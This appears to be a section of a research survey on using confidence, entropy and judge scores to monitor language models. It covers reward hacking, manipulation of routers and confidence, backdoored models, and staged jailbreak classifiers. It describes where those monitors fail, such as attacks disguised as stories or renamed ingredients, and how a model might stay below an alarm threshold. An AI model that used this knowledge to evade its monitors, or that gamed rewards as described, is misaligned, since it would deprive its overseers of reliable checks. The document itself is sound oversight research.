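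Good calibration is not enough for a monitor, because a calibrated score may still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training for calibration, including with Ma and colleagues' method. One reason may be that reinforcement learning can only reward statements the model produces, so a model that almost never outputs "20%" has little chance to learn when to output it. The paper's method instead computes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that number directly.

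### Optimising against a judge's score

Developers also train models to get high ratings from a reward model, a judge whose score serves as the reward. As with certainty, the risk is that training finds outputs that the judge overrates. In earlier work, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described how true performance worsened as a model moved further towards high scores from the reward model.

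In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model using scores from a fixed copy of the original model. Around step 100, the trained model began to append an extra problem, already solved, to its answers. The fixed copy gave this text high scores because it was very predictable. Answer length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The scorer measured certainty, not quality, but like a judge, it was separate from the trained model and did not change during training.

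When the scorer was updated along with the model, Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation, and self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better than it did after GRPO. They concluded that an up-to-date scorer prevents reward hacking. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because Lu and colleagues' 2026 Intuitor runs also used the current model's certainty and still collapsed. An updated scorer may block one kind of exploitation but still let the model become confident without being right.

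Recent evidence that compares a reward model's score with true accuracy is weaker. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on human preferences with three levels of caution, meaning how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. They then optimised each version against three small reward models while measuring its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward score had grown more than accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The totals were 31, 43 and 146, from the least to the most cautious version. They conclude that cautious training makes reward hacking worse.

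The data don't support this conclusion. Three values fall into a particular order by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance below 5% can't come from the ordering alone. The reward score also grew less than accuracy for most of the training, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The difference reached −3 million in the least cautious version, probably because the formula divides by a starting accuracy of zero, which it replaces with about 0.0000001. Dividing an accuracy of 36% by that number gives about 3 million.

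This experiment is therefore not reliable evidence of how large the problem is or what causes it. The concern about judge scores is based on the older work and on the general point that training a model to get high ratings also rewards outputs the judge mistakenly rates highly.

### Who can move which number

Users can't set a model's probabilities directly, but they can influence every signal because each one depends on the input they control. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) found that outsiders have shifted the decisions of routers, including commercial ones, and *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that this can raise costs, lower quality or send a query to a less well-guarded model. Outsiders have also shifted confidence scores. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they shifted the confidence a model states, and in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Forced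 Deferral* (2026), they shifted the token probabilities that decide when a cascade escalates.

In a cascade, a user may manipulate the score to get the expensive model at the operator's expense, not to get a wrong answer. The answers then look fine, so a monitor that checks only quality will miss the manipulation. A rise in the escalation rate or the bill is a better warning.

Providers control the log-probabilities that customers receive. They can shorten the list or withhold it. They could also round the values or report those of a different model, and customers of a closed model would have no direct way to check. If the weights are open, anyone can run the text through the model again and compare the log-probabilities, allowing for small numerical differences between machines.

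The weights determine both the text and the probabilities, so whoever trains the model has the most control. In the section on failures that leave no trace, for example, training made the models with planted triggers give false answers with high confidence.

There is very little evidence on whether a model can deliberately change its own entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports the closest result, using open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food". Models trained to follow instructions tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word. When the researchers started the answer with text about a different topic, the entropy of the rest rose, even if the same model had written that text on another occasion. Entropy therefore reacts to a mismatch between a model's plan and the text so far. This doesn't show that models can control their entropy, because nobody asked them to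 change it.

*Distribution Prompting* (2025) searched for prompts that make a model produce a chosen next-token distribution. The control again comes from outside the model. The paper also shows that distributions with the same entropy can have very different shapes, using two that both have an entropy of 7.68.

No published experiment seems to have tested a model that knows a monitor tracks its entropy and tries to stay below the alarm threshold, though this case matters most for oversight. A useful test would tell a model about the threshold, give it a reason to avoid an alarm, and compare its entropy with that of an uninformed copy on the same tasks. It would also have to check whether the text had changed, because a model might lower its average entropy by writing in stock phrases. Self-reported confidence needs no such test, because a model can simply write a higher number.

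### Keeping monitoring signals out of training

A developer who relies on a score for monitoring should not also reward it in training. Lu and colleagues point out that using a statistic as a reward assumes that it will stay informative as the model changes, and their own runs show that this assumption can fail badly. The same rule applies to choosing among checkpoints by a monitor's alarm rate and to discarding training examples that the monitor flags, because both favour models that the monitor doesn't flag, though less strongly than a direct reward does.

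The rule conflicts with common practice, because developers already use entropy in training to shorten reasoning and reduce the compute it needs. *ERR+* (2026) rewards a model when its uncertainty falls from one step to the next. It also describes an earlier method, PEAR, that penalised average entropy during reasoning and lowered accuracy by discouraging useful exploration. After such training, a model's entropy partly reflects what the training rewarded, so a monitor that treats it as a measure of doubt may be wrong.

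Training can affect a score as a side effect even when the score isn't part of the reward, as GRPO's effect on log-probabilities shows. A developer can reduce such side effects with an entropy bonus or a different algorithm. After each round of training, the developer should also remeasure power and the false-alarm rate on outputs from the new model that were labelled without using the score. A shift alarm can prompt this check but can't replace it. Customers of a closed model usually can't tell what its developer rewarded, so they have to repeat the check whenever the provider changes the model.

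## When do scores help a monitor that reads the content?

Reading an output takes time or computation, so an operator who is short of either has to choose which outputs the monitor reads. A score can guide that choice. It might also carry information that the text lacks, which would help even a careful reader. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) make the most ambitious argument that scores carry such information.

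### Does the text leave something out?

Mason and Anand argue that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell knowledge from plausible fabrication. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The honest reply is to state the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if there is no such researcher. A model that sees only the question gives each reply the same probability in both cases. Suppose honesty requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for the right reply in each case. The two probabilities then add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model can be honest in both cases.

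A second theorem shows that training has the same limit. If checking a fabricated reply takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor can't tell it from a grounded reply with the same wording to the same question, and has to give both the same reward. That reward can't teach the model to behave differently in the two cases. Adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on. Mason and Anand propose exporting token entropy along with the text, because they expect entropy to differ between grounded and fabricated answers.

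The first theorem doesn't support this remedy, because a model with the same probabilities in both worlds also has the same entropy. Entropy can help only if the model's weights differ between the worlds, for instance because Dr. Yamamoto's study was in the training data in only one of them. That is plausible, but only an experiment can show how large the difference is.

The second theorem applies only when checking a claim would take too many resources. That condition fails if a reader can search a database of publications for Dr. Yamamoto, and Mason and Anand say that lookups fall outside their result. So do systems in which a second judge rereads the original output. The theorem also covers only a single reply, compared across two worlds. A supervisor could reward honesty on claims that are easy to check, and the model might then also be honest about claims that nobody checks. The machine-checked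 proof shows only that the training update from the one reply is the same in both worlds, and the inference from that to "the model can't learn this" is informal.

Mason and Anand also claim that entropy is hard to fake, since a model that changed its probabilities would change its answers too. They limit the claim to standard training and leave open whether adversarial fine-tuning could break the link. The Intuitor experiments showed that training that rewards certainty already weakens that link.

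### An experiment with 200 questions

The experiment used 100 questions with known answers and 100 without. Of the answerable questions, 80 were about ordinary facts and 20 were about true but implausible ones, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The rest included 25 questions each about fictional people and papers, fictional events, unknowable matters such as the future, and fabricated citations. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered every question, giving 800 responses. Programs and a small language model labelled the responses. One of the two researchers checked 80 of the labels and agreed with 75.

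Self-reported confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.28 to 0.36, because the models were most confident when they made things up. Entropy reached 0.757. Reversing the confidence score would give 0.64 to 0.72, not far below entropy, but an operator can't rely on doing this because stated confidence worked well without reversal for Li and colleagues' search agents.

The 0.757 measures how well entropy separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not good responses from bad ones. Only about 194 of the 800 responses were wrong. Even if all of those were among the 400 responses to unanswerable questions, more than half of the 400 were acceptable, for example because the model declined to answer. Mason and Anand note that honest refusals have low entropy, like confident correct answers.

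The more practical test measured how accurate the system became when it checked a fixed share of responses and replaced the fabrications it found with refusals. The row for random choice is calculated from the 24.2% error rate.

| How the system chose what to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
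| By word count | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

At the smallest budget, 80 checks, selecting responses by entropy found about 47 wrong ones. Selecting by word count found 27, and selecting at random would have found 19. At the largest budget, selecting by entropy found about 115 wrong responses and missed 79. Exporting entropy added only about 2.4% to the cost of running the models.

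Word count is a content-blind score that needs no log-probabilities, although Mason and Anand call it a text-based judge. It trailed entropy by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, even though the researchers had made it less informative by balancing the test set so that right and wrong responses had similar lengths.

Of the judges in the table, only the citation lookup examined what a response said. Mason and Anand tried other features of the text, such as hedging phrases, and combinations of these stayed below an AUROC of 0.70. But counting hedging phrases is very different from reading a response. The experiment shows that entropy is a better guide than word count to which responses to check, but not that a capable reader would gain anything from seeing the entropy.

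The signal may also depend more on the question than on what a particular model knows. Entropy was high on mostly the same questions for all four models, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.76. A classifier that read only the questions might therefore do as well, but nobody tested one. On five other models with up to 671 billion parameters, entropy computed from the five most likely tokens had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88, and the correlation fell to 0.36.

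### Why invented citations look safe

The signal reversed for citations, and invented ones had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand's explanation is that a model can produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" fluently because the format is familiar, whereas a real reference requires specific details that the model predicts less confidently. A rule that flags high entropy would send the real references to the monitor that reads the content and let the invented ones through.

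They dealt with this by treating citations separately and looking up whether the cited source exists. The lookup caught about 13 more errors than entropy alone when 30% of responses were checked, but about five fewer when 10% were checked. Citations made up only an eighth of the questions, which limits how much any special treatment could add to the total. A lookup also can't show that an existing paper supports the claim it's cited for, so someone still has to read the paper.

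### What a score adds to a fixed amount of reading

It is easiest to see how a score helps choose which outputs to read when bad outputs are rare. Suppose a service produces a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad, and a score flags 50% of the bad outputs and 5% of the acceptable ones. It flags 500 bad outputs and 49,950 acceptable ones, so the monitor that reads the content has 50,450 outputs to check.

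| What the reader checks | Outputs read | Bad outputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged by the score | 50,450 | 500 |
| A random sample of the same size | 50,450 | about 50 |
| Outputs flagged by a score unrelated to quality | 50,000 | about 50 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A monitor that reads the outputs flagged by the score finds about ten times as many bad outputs per hour as one that reads a random sample. This ratio is the power (the share of bad outputs flagged) divided by the share of all outputs flagged, here 0.5/0.05045. By the total-variation bound, the advantage disappears if bad outputs have the same score distribution as good ones.

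Real readers also make mistakes. If this one recognises 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the two stages together catch 450 bad outputs and raise about 500 false alarms. If the same reader read all million outputs, it would catch 900 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Adding the score cuts the reading and the false alarms to about a twentieth, but it also halves the number of bad outputs caught.

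That calculation multiplies the two error rates, which is valid only if the stages err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a similar example in which a second judge raises the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to 57%, and shows that the gain disappears if the judge repeats all the first stage's mistakes. A score computed from probabilities and a monitor that reads the content should usually make different mistakes, though both might miss a fluent, conventional falsehood.

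Measured gains range from none to large. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) used token probabilities to choose which answers to verify. Verification meant running tests on programs from the MBPP dataset and comparing final answers on MATH. The selection rule divided each answer's score by the cost of checking it. The table shows the share of checks that found an error when the budget covered 10% or 50% of the cost of verifying everything.

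| Task and model | Random, 10% | Score, 10% | Random, 50% | Score, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, GPT-4o-mini | 51.3% | 51.1% | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| Programs, Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 63.6% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Programs, Llama 3 8B | 63.0% | 71.2% | 64.9% | 67.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 84.8% | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.2% | 52.4% | 24.8% | 26.4% |

In four of the five rows, the advantage shrinks as the budget grows, and it must reach zero when the budget covers everything. A score therefore helps most when the operator can read very little.

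Yang traces part of the problem to scores that work better for some outputs than for others. Of the Qwen3-8B programs that were most expensive to check, 71% were wrong, but the score had no statistically clear relation to which ones were wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each of four price ranges raised the hit rate for Llama 3 8B's programs from 71.2% to 88.2% at the 10% budget. The same change lowered the hit rate for Qwen3-8B on mathematics from 52.4% to 32.2%. An operator needs some labelled outputs to find out whether one threshold or several work better for their traffic.

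The output most likely to be wrong isn't always the one most worth reading. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 to be reviewed. Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by risk left 60.5%, close to the minimum of 60% that so few reviews allow. (Their risk score compares answers with their sources, so it isn't content-blind, but the same question arises for any ranking.)

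Only about 43 of the errors found this way could be corrected directly from the source. When Park and colleagues also ranked answers by how repairable and how serious the suspected error was, the same number of reviews found about 102 correctable errors. But this ranking left more errors unread when weighted by severity. In the one run they broke down by error type, it selected for review none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. An operator looking for dangerous outputs would have to give severity far more weight than ease of repair.

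### Auditing what the score passed

In the example with a million outputs, 500 bad ones are among the 949,550 that the score didn't flag. A reader who sees only flagged outputs will miss them, and the operator can't calculate the score's power without knowing how many there are. A random audit of unflagged outputs can find some of them and provide an estimate of the total.

Suppose the reader checks 10,000 unflagged outputs at random and finds five bad ones. That implies about 475 missed outputs in total, with a 95% interval from roughly 150 to 1,100. Since the reader found 500 bad outputs among those flagged, the score's estimated power is about 51%, with a range of 31% to 76%. The audit increases the reading by a fifth. It is a poor way to catch bad outputs, because it found five where 10,000 flagged outputs would have contained about 99.

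An audit also shows whether the score is useful. Here, about 1% of flagged outputs are bad, compared with 0.05% of unflagged ones. If the two rates were the same, the operator could drop the score and sample at random.

A small audit can make a useless score look effective. If a reader checks 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds no bad ones, up to 0.1% of all unflagged outputs could still be bad (at 95% confidence). That would be about 950 missed outputs, as many as a useless score would miss.

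Random selection also helps catch people who have learned to stay below the threshold, because they can't avoid a random draw. With 10,000 audits, each unflagged output has about a 1% chance of being read. If someone produces 100 harmful outputs with low scores, the auditor has a 65% chance of reading at least one. The auditor must also recognise it as harmful. If the auditor overlooks the same kinds of harm as the regular reader, the audit will underestimate the number of misses.

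### Staged monitors in use

Companies already run monitors in which a cheap first stage selects which outputs a more expensive one reads. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first work to pair activation probes with language-model monitors in this way. As in a routing cascade, the operator pays for the first stage on every output and for the second only on those the first passes on.

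*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several classifier systems that Anthropic tested to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one system, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed roughly 10% of exchanges on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system used an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. Anthropic therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

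| System | Computation, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

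In a month of tests on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates a design of this kind adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve the model, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers.

The saving is clear, but there is only weak evidence that the final system is also harder to break. The four vulnerability rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks. At the third system's rate, the roughly 198,000 attempts against the final system would have produced 1.7 successes on average, so a single success could easily be luck.

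The second stage also has a better chance of catching some attacks if it reads the prompt as well as the output. Attackers persuaded models to use harmless names for dangerous ingredients, such as calling reagents "food flavorings", which a classifier that saw only the output could miss.

A probe isn't a content-blind signal, and token entropy couldn't simply replace it. The second stage reads only what the first stage flags, so the first stage has to catch most of the errors, even if it raises many false alarms. Villani and colleagues' entropy score for hallucinations had a median AUROC of about 0.65. If the scores for errors and for acceptable answers were normally distributed with equal spread, catching 90% of the errors would mean also sending 77% of the acceptable answers to the second stage, which would save the operator less than a quarter of the reading. A score this weak is a poor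 way to decide which outputs to skip, though it can usefully set the order in which they are read.

Google DeepMind tried a different way to detect requests to Gemini that might help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) relied on their probe when its score was very low or very high, and sent only the prompts in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. They estimated that such a combination would cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt, though the margins of error were wide.

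The two stages had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, and Flash missed 9%. When another model disguised each attack as a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

*StepShield* (2026) monitored AI agents with fixed text-matching rules as the first stage. The rules decided 74.2% of the agents' steps, and a language model judged the rest for $0.0003 a step. The saving barely changed when rogue runs became more common. As their share rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the judge rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. This makes costs predictable, but it also implies that the judge received only about 35% of the steps in rogue runs, against 25% in the others. The rules alone decided the remaining steps, so the quality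 of the monitor depends heavily on how often they were right.

Some operators monitor everything where the stakes are high. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment and acknowledges that this takes significant compute.

### Letting the score vote

A score can also give evidence about an output the reader has already seen. Suppose a reader puts the odds that an output is bad at 1 to 4, and the output's entropy is in a range twice as common among bad outputs as among good ones. If the reader's judgment and the entropy are independent given whether the output is bad, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability that it is bad rises from 20% to 33%.

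Anthropic's final system works on this principle. For each escalated exchange, it adds the probe's log-odds, weighted 0.55, to the classifier's, weighted 0.45. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe's scores correlating less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores do with each other.

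No comparable result supports adding token entropy to a monitor that reads the content. When Dubey removed surprisal from a monitor that already used text and action data, the AUROC didn't change. A signal that is weak by itself can still help if its errors differ from the monitor's, but an operator would need to test this on labelled outputs, using the monitor's judgement alone as the baseline.

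Averaging is particularly risky when the score is content-blind. Suppose a reader gives a harmful answer log-odds of +1, a 73% probability of being bad, while the answer's low entropy translates to log-odds of −2, or 12%. The plain average is −0.5, or 38%, so a monitor with a 50% threshold would let the answer through. Raising an alarm whenever either the reader or the score flags the answer avoids this, but if false alarms are independent, with rates of 1% for the reader and 5% for the score, the combined rate would be almost 6%.

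### When people may not read the text

Privacy can rule out reading the content even when the budget allows it. Online services faced this problem before chatbot providers did, because end-to-end encryption prevents a provider from seeing its users' messages. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people from 11 companies and organisations, including WhatsApp and the Wikimedia Foundation, between April and June 2021. She called a technique content-oblivious if it doesn't require the provider to be able to open users' content at will.

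According to Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*, more of these providers used user reports to detect abuse than any other method, and they considered user reports the most useful method for most types of abuse. The main exception was child sexual abuse imagery, for which they strongly favoured automatic scanning. They were evenly divided over which method was most useful for other child sexual exploitation and for spam.

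The survey is small and more than five years old, and it offers limited support for monitoring by scores. User reports are content-oblivious only for the provider, since the person reporting a message has read it. Such reports work when the recipient is the victim, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack has no reason to report a useful answer.

An AI company's servers have to process the text to produce an answer, so a program can read it there and pass on only a score, an option that providers of encrypted messaging lack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such a system, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems examine related interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only an alert's category and severity. The company began rolling it out on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog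 post by the consultancy Convective. The staff are like a content-blind monitor that receives a judge score, with the automated systems as the judge.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic hold that checking each interaction separately isn't enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either request could be innocent, so a monitor has to connect them. Keeping only a score for each conversation would lose the details showing that both concern the same company.

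Anthropic at first responded by keeping business customers' data for 30 days for its most capable models. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. The company then announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Automated monitoring analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer's reviewers, who are allowed to read the text. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November.

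The two designs differ in who can tell a false alarm from a real one. An OpenAI employee who sees "cyber, high severity" can't tell whether the activity is malicious or legitimate unless the customer chooses to share the conversation. Under Anthropic's design, the customer's staff can check, which works well against stolen credentials but less well if the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI makes one exception to its rule for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for people to review because the law requires it to report them.
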